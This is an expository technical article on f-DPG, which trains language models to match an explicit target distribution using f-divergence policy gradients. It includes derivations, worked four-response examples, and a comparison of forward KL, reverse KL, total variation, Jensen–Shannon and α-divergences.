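# Fitting language models to an explicit target distribution with f-divergence policy gradients

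## Background: stating the wanted behaviour as a target distribution

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of text, then train it further so that its responses are more helpful, avoid insults or solve problems correctly. This later stage is usually described as raising the average reward, where a reward is a number that scores each response. In distribution matching, the developer instead specifies a target distribution, which sets how probable each possible response should be, and trains the model until its own probabilities come close. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, introduced f-DPG, a general method for this training. DPG stands for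 "distributional policy gradient", and f is the convex function that determines how the method measures closeness.

### Sampling and scoring

Most language models are autoregressive: at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response x, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, including that of the special symbol that ends the response:

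π(x) = π(x₁) × π(x₂ | x₁) × … × π(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) × π(end | x₁…xₙ)

A model in this form supports two operations. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to the current probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the end symbol is drawn. Scoring means computing the probability of an existing text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, including the end symbol. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, and 0.5 to stopping straight after it, the response "Yes" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. However, many distributions over text come with no procedure for drawing samples from them, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

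The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written π. The base model, written a, is the same model before this training starts. When the model is given prompts, each prompt has its own target distribution, but the formulas below omit the prompt to save space.

### Two separate decisions

Go and colleagues sort methods for aligning language models by how they construct the target distribution and how they approximate it. Many methods produce a distribution over responses without ever stating it as a target, including instructions in the prompt, safety filters during generation and fine-tuning on hand-picked examples.

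One reason to state the target distribution explicitly is that it helps locate the source of a failure. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) ran 17 experiments with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in which every generated text had to meet a condition such as containing the word "Paris". Their target distribution met the condition 100% of the time by construction, but after 30,000 training steps their policies met it less often on average. Since the target was right, the shortfall could only come from the policies' approximation of it, so that is where one should look for a remedy. With a training objective that mixes reward and penalties, the same shortfall could come from a failure of training or from the objective's true optimum.

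### Three forms of target

The targets in this literature all multiply the base model's probability by a non-negative weight and then rescale:

p(x) = P(x) / Z, where P(x) = a(x) × weight(x) and Z is the sum of P(x) over all responses

Papers often call P an energy-based model. Z is the normalizing constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one and has to be estimated from samples during training. The three forms differ only in the weight.

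The filtered target suits a rule that a response either keeps or breaks. Go and colleagues give the example of a model that must never produce a curse word. Let b(x) be 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails:

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z

The target gives failing responses probability zero and keeps passing ones in the same proportions to each other. If the base model produces one passing response twice as often as another, so does the target. Here Z is the acceptance rate, the probability that a response from the base model passes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, where they use a proof checker as the filter.

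Helpfulness is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no check fits it poorly. The tilted target uses a numerical reward r(x), often the output of a second model that predicts human ratings:

p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

A large positive β keeps the target close to the base model, while a small one gives the reward more weight and moves most of the probability to the highest-scoring responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward with a KL penalty implicitly targets this same distribution.

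Suppose only four responses are possible, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2. If β = 1, the weights are 1, e, e and e², where e ≈ 2.718. We will use this example again in later sections.

| Response | Base a(x) | Reward r(x) | P(x) = a(x)exp(r(x)) | Tilted target p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.195 |
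| 4 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.177 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z ≈ 2.093 | 1 (up to rounding) |

Response 4 has the highest reward but is still the least probable, because the base model rarely produces it. Response 2 remains twice as probable as response 3 because their rewards are equal. The response with zero reward keeps almost a quarter of the probability. At β = 0.5, the probability of response 4 would rise to about 0.42. Filtering for responses with a reward of at least 1 instead gives Z = 0.5 and target probabilities of 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

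Some wishes concern no single response. There is nothing wrong with a generated biography of a man, but there is if nearly all generated biographies are about men. Khalifa and colleagues found this in a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, where only 7.4% of the generated texts were about women. For such cases they proposed a moment-constrained target ("moment" being a statistician's word for an average):

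p(x) = a(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z

Each feature φᵢ is a measurement of a response, for example 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the average each feature should have under the target, here 0.5, and then finds the coefficients λᵢ that produce it. With one yes-or-no feature, simple algebra gives the coefficient. The weight exp(λ) on each biography of a woman must offset the original imbalance of 92.6 to 7.4, so exp(λ) ≈ 12.5 and λ ≈ 2.53.

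When there are several features, Khalifa and colleagues fit the coefficients numerically. They draw a large batch of texts from the base model, weight each text by exp(Σλφ), and compute the weighted average of every feature. They then adjust the λs by gradient descent until these averages are close to the desired ones. They regard this as the easy half of the problem because it does not involve the policy. They stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single average permits an error of up to 0.1, so their "50%" target may have been anywhere between 40% and 60%. The trained policy reached roughly 36%. In another run they asked for 40% of biographies to be about scientists, up from 1.5%, and got about 20%, a gap too large for the tolerance to explain.

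The same framework covers mixed requests, such as that every text be about sport and half mention a woman. It also includes the other two forms. A tilted target has the reward as its only feature, with coefficient 1/β. A filtered target has the check as its only feature, with a desired average of exactly 1. No finite coefficient can reach that average if the base model sometimes fails the check, so the filtered target is the limit as the coefficient goes to infinity.

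### Forward and reverse KL

To call a target "close" to the base model, or a policy close to the target, one needs a measure of difference. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions q₁ and q₂ it is

KL(q₁||q₂) = Σ q₁(x) log( q₁(x) / q₂(x) )

with natural logarithms and the sum running over all responses. It is the average of the log-ratio over samples from q₁, the distribution in the first position. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and in general swapping the arguments changes its value.

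In this field, forward KL means KL(p||π) and reverse KL means KL(π||p), where p is the target and π is the policy. At the start of training, when the policy is the base model, the four-response example with the tilted target has a forward KL of 0.199 and a reverse KL of 0.188. The two values are close because no response has a probability near zero under only one of the distributions.

Forward and reverse KL differ sharply for the filtered target (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With the base model as the policy, forward KL is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but reverse KL is infinite, because the policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that has probability 0 under the target. A policy that always produces response 2 has a reverse KL of only 0.51, because that response has high probability under the target, but its forward KL is infinite, because it never produces responses 3 and 4. So forward KL is large when the policy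 gives too little probability to responses that are likely under the target, and reverse KL is large when the policy gives too much to responses that are unlikely under it. Kruszewski and colleagues use the common labels "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a region of high probability.

### Why each target is the closest one

A developer who wants a model that never uses curse words could choose from many target distributions, including one that answers every prompt with "Hello". Of all distributions that always pass the check, the filtered target has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

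Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Let q be any distribution that always passes. Wherever q has probability, the check equals 1, so a(x) = Z p(x). Putting this into the definition of KL(q||a) gives

KL(q||a) = KL(q||p) + log(1/Z)

The last term does not depend on q, so the sum is smallest when KL(q||p) is zero, which happens only when q equals p. In the example, the smallest sum for a policy that always passes is log(1/Z) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. For the policy that always produces response 2, KL(q||p) is 0.51, which brings the sum to 1.20.

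For the tilted target the condition is a fixed average reward. Writing out KL(q||p) for an arbitrary distribution q gives

KL(q||p) = KL(q||a) − (average reward under q)/β + log Z

Among distributions with the same average reward as p, the last two terms are constant, so the q closest to p is also the closest to a. That q is p itself. The tilted target in the table has an average reward of about 0.94, compared with 0.55 for the base model, and its divergence from the base model is 0.199. A distribution that produces response 1 about 53% of the time and response 4 about 47% of the time has the same average reward as the target, but its divergence from the base model is 1.08, more than five times as much.

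The argument carries over to moment constraints with Σλφ in place of r/β. Khalifa and colleagues take the general theorem from information geometry, which treats distributions as points in a space. For every distribution c that satisfies the constraints, KL(c||a) = KL(c||p) + KL(p||a). They call this a Pythagorean identity because it has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared distance. If the base model were uniform, the closest distribution would be the one with maximum entropy, so choosing the closest distribution generalizes the maximum entropy principle that E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957.

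"Closest" here means smallest KL(q||a), with the candidate first. The reverse, KL(a||q), could not rank the candidates for a filter because it is infinite for every q that rules out something the base model can produce. The benefit of staying close to the base model depends on how good that model is. Khalifa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that open-ended writing has no reference answers, so the original model has to serve as the standard for fluency. But a filtered target also leaves any bias among the passing responses unchanged.

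### Why the target has scores but no sampler

P(x) is easy to compute for any given response. We run the base model to get a(x), run the check or the reward model, and multiply. We can also compare the probabilities of two responses without knowing Z, because it cancels in their ratio. In the table, response 2 is 0.815/0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as probable as response 1. But turning P(x) into an actual probability requires Z, which is a sum over every possible response. The sum is trivial with four responses, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 40 tokens long, it has around 10¹⁸⁸ terms.

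An estimate of Z would still not provide samples. To generate from the target token by token, one would need its next-token probabilities, and those depend on the future:

p(next token | text so far) = a(next token | text so far) × W(after) / W(before)

W is the average weight over all the base model's possible completions of the text, evaluated once with the token added and once without it. For a filter, W is the chance that the completed text will pass. The base model doesn't compute W, and computing it exactly requires going through every completion.

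Deleting a forbidden token from the options at every step and rescaling the rest can give the wrong distribution. Kim and colleagues show this with a filter that forbids the token "bad". Suppose the base model begins with "good" or "very", with probability 0.5 each. After "good" it stops. After "very" it continues with "bad" 90% of the time and with "nice" 10% of the time. The filtered target gives "good" a probability of 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91 and "very nice" 0.09, but deleting "bad" at each step gives them 0.5 each. No output contains "bad", but "very nice" is more than five times as common as it should be, because the procedure doesn't lower the probability of "very" at the first step to reflect how often "bad" follows it.

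Kim and colleagues also prove that the difficulty is sometimes unavoidable if P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no efficient method for finding them. Under that assumption, there is an efficient base model and an efficient check whose filtered distribution no efficient autoregressive model can match exactly. In their construction, the base model generates a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the check verifies the solution. An autoregressive model of the filtered distribution would give a puzzle positive probability only if the puzzle had a solution, so computing that probability would reveal whether a solution exists, which is supposed to be intractable. The theorem concerns a pair built for the proof and doesn't establish that everyday filters are this hard. Dymetman reports an unproved suspicion that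 standard models can't match the target even when the check is for one specific word.

Rejection sampling is a simple way to get exact samples from a filtered target. It draws from the base model until a response passes, which takes 1/Z draws on average. For a curse-word filter, that may be close to one draw. Khalifa and colleagues also tried requiring the word "amusing", which appears in about 6 of every 100,000 GPT-2 samples, so each usable text would take about 17,000 draws. Rejection sampling also works for the tilted target if the reward has a known maximum. Each draw is then kept with probability exp((r(x) − maximum)/β), which keeps about 28% of draws in the four-response example. Markov chain methods, which move from text to text and approach the target in the long run, apply more widely. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) takes this approach,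 but Kim and colleagues found that the chain they tried converged too slowly to be practical.

Training a policy to imitate the target moves the extra computation to before deployment, so each response then takes only one ordinary pass of generation. However, the trained policy only approximates the target. A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so training can make forbidden responses rare but cannot exclude them.

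### The ordinary policy gradient

The training procedure is a modification of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE looks for the policy with the highest average reward. Write R(x) for the reward and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, that is, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The average reward is the sum of π(x)R(x) over all responses, and only π(x) depends on the parameters. Since ∇π(x) = π(x)∇log π(x), by the rule for differentiating a logarithm,

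∇(average reward) = Σ π(x) R(x) ∇log π(x)

The right-hand side is again an average over the policy's own samples, so one can estimate it without enumerating every possible response. One samples a response, computes its reward, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes this response more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward, then repeats this with many samples.

In this formula, the average of ∇log π(x) over the policy's samples is zero. The average is Σ π(x)∇log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x), which is the gradient of the total probability. This total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. We can therefore subtract any constant from the reward without changing the average gradient. Practitioners subtract the average reward, which they call a baseline, so that individual gradient estimates vary less.

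If each response in the four-response example has its own parameter, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these parameters, then the REINFORCE gradient for a response's parameter is π(x) × (R(x) − average reward). At the start, the average reward is 0.55 and the four gradients are −0.275, 0.135, 0.068 and 0.073. Response 4 has a smaller gradient than response 2 despite its higher reward, because the policy seldom samples it. With enough training, the policy still converges on response 4, because the average reward reaches its maximum of 2 only when the policy produces that response every time, whereas the tilted target gives it a probability of 0.177.

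REINFORCE by itself finds the best response, but the aim here is to reproduce a distribution. Using P(x) as the reward does not help. When Khalifa and colleagues tried this with a target for very positive text, all 10,000 samples from the policy were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" With a yes-or-no reward, the problem takes another form, which Dymetman describes as a degeneracy. Every distribution that always passes the check earns the maximum average reward of 1, so the objective does not favour the filtered target over a policy that repeats a single passing response.

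In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) adapted REINFORCE to minimize forward KL from the target to the policy. Their method, distributional policy gradient, uses the REINFORCE update with P(x)/π(x) in place of R(x), so a response gets less weight if the policy already produces it often. They tested it on artificial strings of 30 binary digits, where it matched the target about as well as training on exact samples did. Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in 2020 and added the theory of filtered and moment-constrained targets. The method still worked only with forward KL, while reward maximization with a KL penalty, which amounts to minimizing reverse KL, had a separate literature. Go and colleagues unified the two in 2023 with f-DPG, which fits a policy to any target that can be scored, using any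 f-divergence.

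## Deriving the gradient for any f-divergence

All versions of f-DPG use the same gradient formula. To derive it, we need a definition of the f-divergence that still works when some responses have zero probability under the target.

### The definition

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each response. Its generator f is a convex function on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0. If the target p gives every response a positive probability, the f-divergence of the policy π from p is

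D_f(π||p) = Σ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) )

This is the average of f over samples from the target. The generator f(t) = −log t gives Σ p log(p/π), which is forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. The generator f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

An f-divergence is never negative. Since f is convex and f(1) = 0, it lies on or above its tangent at t = 1, so f(t) ≥ f′(1)(t − 1), where f′ is the derivative of f. When t = π(x)/p(x), the average of t − 1 over the target p is Σπ(x) − Σp(x) = 0, so the divergence, which is the average of f(t), is at least zero. It is zero when π = p, and if f is strictly convex at t = 1, it is zero only when π = p.

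With a filtered target, p(x) = 0 for every response that fails the check, so the ratio π(x)/p(x) is undefined. The policy still gives these responses some probability, because a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability.

To find what such a response should contribute, we can let p(x) shrink towards zero while π(x) stays fixed. Writing t for the ratio π(x)/p(x), the response's term in the sum is p(x) f(t) = π(x) × f(t)/t. As t grows without limit, f(t)/t approaches the slope of f far out to the right, written f′(∞). The full definition adds this contribution for all the responses that the target rules out:

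D_f(π||p) = Σ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) ) + f′(∞) × π(p = 0)

The sum now covers only responses with p(x) > 0, and π(p = 0) is the policy's total probability on all other responses. With the generators above, f′(∞) is 0 for forward KL, 1/2 for total variation and infinite for reverse KL. The last term is defined as zero when π(p = 0) is zero, even if f′(∞) is infinite.

In the four-response example, the filtered target is (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the base model gives each passing response half of its target probability. For total variation, the sum contributes f(0.5) = 0.25 and the extra term contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, giving the correct total of 0.5.

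For reverse KL, leaving out the extra term would be worse. For a model that passes the check half the time, the sum alone is 0.5 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.35, and a valid divergence can't be negative. The sum is lowest, at about −0.37, when the model passes only 37% of the time, so minimizing it would make the model fail more often. With the extra term, the reverse KL is infinite, so it can't serve as the objective for this target.

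### The theorem and its proof

Go and colleagues prove that

∇D_f(π||p) = E_π[ f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇log π(x) ]

Here E_π is the average over responses sampled from the policy, and f′(π(x)/p(x)) means f′(∞) wherever p(x) = 0. The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. The theorem requires the policy's support either to contain the target's support at every parameter setting or to be the same at every setting. A standard language model meets both conditions because its support is always the set of all strings.

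The proof takes the gradient of each part of the definition. For a response with p(x) > 0, the target probability is a constant, so the chain rule gives

∇[ p(x) f( π(x)/p(x) ) ] = p(x) × f′( π(x)/p(x) ) × ∇π(x)/p(x) = f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇π(x)

The two factors of p(x) cancel. Replacing ∇π(x) with π(x)∇log π(x), the same step as in the derivation of REINFORCE, gives

π(x) f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ∇log π(x)

Responses with zero probability under the target add f′(∞) times their total policy probability to the divergence. The gradient of this term is the sum of π(x) f′(∞) ∇log π(x) over those responses, which has the same form as the gradient for the other responses.

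The remaining responses, if any, are those that the target can produce and the policy can't. They contribute f(0) times their total target probability, where f(0) is the limit of f at zero. Under the first support condition there are none, and under the second the set never changes, so the gradient of this part is zero in both cases. Adding up the parts gives a sum weighted by π(x), which is the average over the policy's samples in the theorem.

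The definition averages over the target, which we can't sample from. The cancellation removes p(x) as the weight of each response, and the logarithm step replaces it with π(x), so we need samples only from the policy. The target still appears in the ratio π(x)/p(x), which we can compute using only the sampled response's scores and an estimate of the normalizing constant.

The theorem also assumes that f has a derivative wherever we evaluate it. The generator of total variation has no derivative at t = 1. Go and colleagues argue that we can ignore this exception because the parameter settings that give some response a ratio of exactly 1 have zero volume in parameter space.

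### The sign of the update

The gradient points towards a larger divergence, so training has to step the other way. For a sampled response x and a step size η, the update is

θ ← θ + η × ( −f′( π(x)/p(x) ) ) × ∇log π(x)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The factor −f′(π(x)/p(x)) is the pseudo-reward, and it sits where REINFORCE has the reward. Since f is convex, f′ never decreases as its argument grows. A response that the policy overproduces relative to the target therefore never gets a larger pseudo-reward than one that it underproduces, whichever divergence we choose.

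In the copy of the 2023 paper that carries the ICML proceedings notice, Go and colleagues state the theorem correctly but omit a minus sign from two formulas. Algorithm 1 adds η f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x) to the parameters, and the section on baselines equates the gradient of the divergence with the average of the pseudo-reward times ∇log π(x). Implemented as written, the algorithm would increase the divergence. With forward KL, for instance, the more the target favours a sampled response, the more the update would lower its probability. The mistake is probably confined to the write-up, since the divergences in the paper's experiments mostly fall during training. Kruszewski and colleagues give the formula with the correct sign.

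### Swapping the arguments

Some papers write the divergence with the target first, as D_f(p||π). The theorem covers this order too, with a different generator. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ π(x) f( p(x)/π(x) ) = Σ p(x) × ( π(x)/p(x) ) × f( p(x)/π(x) )

The right-hand side is an f-divergence in the original order, with the generator f*(t) = t·f(1/t), so D_f(p||π) = D_f*(π||p). For f(t) = −log t, this gives f*(t) = t log t, the generator of the other KL divergence. The generator of total variation is unchanged because total variation is symmetric.

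To get the pseudo-reward in this order, we differentiate f*. With u = p(x)/π(x), the result is

−f*′(π(x)/p(x)) = u f′(u) − f(u)

Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, had already published a gradient with this weight for variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. They also proved a converse, that any differentiable increasing function of u is the weight for some f-divergence, which let them choose the weights without writing down a generator. They set the weights by ranking the samples in a batch by u, so that one very large ratio could not dominate the update.

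Go and colleagues credit this result and describe their own as more general because it allows for responses that only one of the two distributions can produce. They call this crucial for language models, where the target often rules out responses the policy can generate. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because the 2018 formula extends to these responses whenever f(0) is finite. With the target first, they have u = 0 instead of an infinite ratio. The 2023 theorem adds explicit support conditions and a proof that handles the zeros.

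### A baseline is a change of generator

As in REINFORCE, we can subtract a constant from the weight without changing the average gradient. Go and colleagues add a second explanation for this, in which the constant changes the generator and leaves the divergence alone. Take any number B and let

g(t) = f(t) − B(t − 1)

The new function g is convex, with g(1) = 0 and g′(t) = f′(t) − B. The added term contributes −B times the average of π(x)/p(x) − 1 over the target. If the target gives every response positive probability, this average is zero. With a filtered target, the average is −π(p = 0), because the sum leaves out the failing responses, so the term contributes Bπ(p = 0). But g′(∞) is also lower than f′(∞) by B, which contributes −Bπ(p = 0) and cancels it. So D_g = D_f in every case, and applying the theorem to g gives the same gradient, with f′ − B in place of f′ in the formula.

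Subtracting B(t − 1) from the generator f(t) adds B to the pseudo-reward, −f′. Subtracting the average pseudo-reward therefore means setting B to the average of f′ over the policy's samples. For forward KL, f(t) = −log t, so f′(π(x)/p(x)) = −p(x)/π(x), and its average under π is −Σp(x) = −1. With B = −1, the generator becomes −log t + t − 1 and the pseudo-reward becomes p(x)/π(x) − 1.

This baseline stays the same throughout training, unlike the average reward in ordinary REINFORCE, which shifts with every update and needs a fresh estimate each time. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) use the unnormalized weight P(x)/π(x), for which the baseline is Z. They point out that one can estimate Z from all the samples drawn since training began.

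### Why the pseudo-reward is not a reward

Unlike an ordinary reward, which depends only on the response, the pseudo-reward also depends on the policy, so it changes during training. Korbak and colleagues show that the gradient of its average therefore has two terms, one for the change in how often the policy produces each response and one for the change in the pseudo-reward itself. The f-DPG update uses only the first term, so it does not maximize the average pseudo-reward unless the second term is zero, as it is for reverse KL.

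Forward KL is a clear example. The average of p(x)/π(x) over the policy's samples is 1 for every policy that can produce everything the target can, so there is nothing to maximize and the two terms cancel exactly. Following the first term alone still reduces the divergence. Because the average pseudo-reward is constant, plotting it can't show whether a forward-KL run is making progress.

The same two terms cause a different error when a programmer estimates the divergence itself from the policy's samples and lets the software differentiate the estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls the terms the score-function derivative, which comes from the sampling, and the path-wise derivative, which comes from the estimate. We need both, but automatic differentiation computes only the path-wise one. For reverse KL, the estimate is the average of log π(x) − log p(x). Its path-wise derivative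 is the average of ∇log π(x), which is zero apart from sampling noise, so the update has no systematic direction. Tang and Munos (2025) report in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a number of open-source projects and papers differentiate KL estimates this way. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (November 2026) still warns against it.

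Another shortcut is to treat each sample's contribution to the divergence as a fixed reward, which keeps only the score-function derivative. This works for reverse KL because the omitted term averages to zero, but it generally gives a biased gradient for other divergences. *OPD+* (2026) explains this bias for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher on text that the student generates. Its corrected weight is u f′(u) − f(u), the same as the one from 2018. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also keeps both terms, and derives the f-DPG formula by adding them and simplifying.

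A safe implementation computes the pseudo-reward, tells the software to treat it as a constant, and then differentiates its product with log π(x). Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, offer an alternative, a loss that the software can differentiate directly. Writing Δ for log π(x) − log p(x), the loss for one sampled response is

L(Δ) = ∫ ( f′(eˢ) − f′(1) ) ds, with s running from 0 to Δ

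The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is f′(π(x)/p(x)) − f′(1), so the loss has the theorem's gradient with f′(1) as the baseline. The loss is Δ²/2 for reverse KL and Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 for forward KL. Both are smallest at Δ = 0, where the policy gives the response its target probability.

This loss also works on responses from another model, such as an older copy of the policy. Matching the target still minimizes the loss, provided the other model can produce every response the target can. However, the gradient on these responses is no longer the gradient of the f-divergence, so if the policy can't match the target exactly, training may converge to a different policy than minimizing the f-divergence would.

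### Many prompts

A model that answers prompts needs to match a separate target for each of them. Go and colleagues draw prompts c from a fixed distribution and minimize the average divergence between the policy's responses to c and the target p_c. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the theorem carries over directly:

∇E_c[ D_f( π(·|c) || p_c ) ] = E_c E_π[ f′( π(x|c)/p_c(x) ) ∇log π(x|c) ]

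In one of their experiments, the prompts are news articles and the responses are summaries. The target for each article keeps only summaries that mention at least four named entities, such as people or places, all of which must appear in the article. The base model passes this check more often on some articles than on others, so each article has its own normalizing constant.

Averaging in this way gives a hard prompt the same weight as an easy one. If we instead filtered the joint distribution of prompts and responses, the target would scale each prompt's probability in proportion to the base model's success rate on it, so hard prompts would almost disappear. A prompt on which the base model never succeeds has no filtered target under either approach, because its normalizing constant is zero.

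The baseline can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the response whose weight it adjusts. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore sample several responses to each prompt and subtract the average pseudo-reward of the other responses from each response's own. Including the response's own pseudo-reward in that average would bias the gradient mildly, multiplying its expected value by 1 − 1/n for n responses per prompt.

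### Forward KL as weighted maximum likelihood

The 2019 algorithm of Parshakova and colleagues is the case f(t) = −log t. Since f′(t) = −1/t, the pseudo-reward is p(x)/π(x), which equals P(x)/(Zπ(x)). Z is a constant that only rescales the step size, so the original update could leave it out.

This update is closely related to ordinary supervised training. If we had samples from the target, we could train the policy to give them high probability, which is maximum-likelihood training. The average direction of the updates would be Σp(x)∇log π(x). This minimizes forward KL, because the rest of that divergence, Σp(x) log p(x), does not depend on the policy. Without such samples we can use importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to represent another:

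Σ p(x) ∇log π(x) = Σ π(x) × ( p(x)/π(x) ) × ∇log π(x)

In the four-response example with the tilted target, the weights at the start are 0.48, 1.30, 1.30 and 3.53. Response 4 makes up only 5% of the policy's samples but 18% of the target, and its weight of 3.53 compensates for the difference. If each response has its own parameter, as before, the average update for a parameter is p(x) − π(x), which gives −0.261, 0.090, 0.045 and 0.127. This update raises response 4 faster than response 2, the reverse of what REINFORCE did at this point. The average update falls to zero once the policy equals the target.

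The samples can come from a third distribution q, and the weight is then P(x)/q(x). Parshakova and colleagues did this because training had trouble converging when they sampled from the policy, which they attributed partly to the constantly changing sampling distribution. They sampled from a frozen copy of the policy and replaced it only when the current policy did better on held-out data. If q remains the base model and the target is a filter, the weight is 1 for a passing response and 0 for a failing one. As Kruszewski and colleagues note, the method then amounts to supervised training on the base model's responses that pass the filter.

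## Choosing the divergence: what each one rewards and penalizes

The choice of f affects an f-DPG update only through the pseudo-reward, −f′(π(x)/p(x)). The pseudo-reward is easiest to read as a function of u = p(x)/π(x), which is above 1 when the policy produces a response too rarely and below 1 when too often. Go and colleagues trained policies with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon. Kruszewski and colleagues later used the α-divergences, a family with an adjustable parameter α.

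| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Pseudo-reward | At u = 0 | For large u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | u | 0 | grows like u |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log u − 1 | −∞ | grows like log u |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | 0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | −0.5 | stays at 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(1 + u) − log 2 | −log 2 ≈ −0.69 | grows like log u |
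| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (t^α − αt − (1−α)) / (α(α−1)) | (u^(1−α) − 1) / (1−α) | −1/(1−α) | grows like u^(1−α) |

The column for u = 0 gives the pseudo-reward of a response with zero probability under the target. We can drop the −1 from the reverse KL pseudo-reward because a constant acts only as a baseline.

Forward KL gives very large weights to responses that the policy produces too rarely. With the filter that requires the word "amusing", a passing response starts with a ratio of target to policy probability of about 17,000, which is also its pseudo-reward under forward KL. Its pseudo-reward is about 9 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.5 under total variation. A few rare samples can therefore dominate a forward-KL update and make the gradient noisy. Forward KL only mildly penalizes responses that the policy produces too often. A response that fails the filter gets 0, or −1 after subtracting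 the baseline, however often the policy produces it.

Reverse KL's pseudo-reward falls without bound as the ratio approaches zero, so it most strongly penalizes responses that the target almost excludes.

Total variation's pseudo-reward depends only on whether a response is too rare or too common. A response that is 1% too rare gets the same 0.5 as one that is a thousand times too rare. This protects training from outliers, but it is a problem when the policy is close to the target. The other pseudo-rewards all approach a constant there, which the baseline removes, while total variation's stay at 0.5 and −0.5.

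Jensen–Shannon combines the milder side of each KL divergence. When u is small, log(1 + u) is close to u, so the pseudo-reward is close to forward KL's, up to a constant, and is bounded below. When u is large, it grows like log u, as reverse KL's does. Go and colleagues consider Jensen–Shannon a reasonable default because its pseudo-reward is smooth and moderate in both directions.

Their Jensen–Shannon values are twice the usual ones because the generator in the table adds KL(π||m) and KL(p||m), where m = (π + p)/2, instead of averaging them. The usual average is at most log 2. For training, this only doubles the step size, but their reported divergences need to be halved to be comparable with other work. The Jensen–Shannon values below are on the usual scale.

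When the policy is already close to the target, the choice among the smooth divergences hardly matters. Near u = 1, every pseudo-reward in the table except that of total variation is approximately a constant plus a multiple of u − 1. The multiple is 1/2 for Jensen–Shannon and 1 for the others, so the updates differ only in scale. The pseudo-rewards differ by more than scale for responses whose ratio is far from 1.

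### The α-divergences

Putting the generator from the table into the definition of an f-divergence gives

D_α(π||p) = ( 1 − Σ π(x)^α p(x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) )

The formula also holds for a filtered target, because the extra term for ruled-out responses cancels part of the sum. The divergence approaches forward KL as α approaches 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. At α = 0.5 it is four times the squared Hellinger distance, a symmetric measure that compares the square roots of the probabilities.

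The parameter α controls how sensitive the pseudo-reward is to rare responses. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the pseudo-reward for the ratio of 17,000 from about 259 to about 16. It also increases the penalty at u = 0, from −2 at α = 0.5 to −10 at α = 0.9 and −100 at α = 0.99.

Other fields often number the α-divergences in the opposite direction. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), a paper on approximate inference, puts the exponent α on the target's probability, so that α = 1 is forward KL and α = 0 is reverse KL. Setting α = 0.25 in α-DPG therefore corresponds to α = 0.75 in that paper. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) warns that the notation varies between papers and mentions another version that replaces α with 2α − 1.

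### The four responses at the start of training

The next table gives the pseudo-rewards for the four-response example with the tilted target, when the policy is still the base model. It leaves out the constant for reverse KL.

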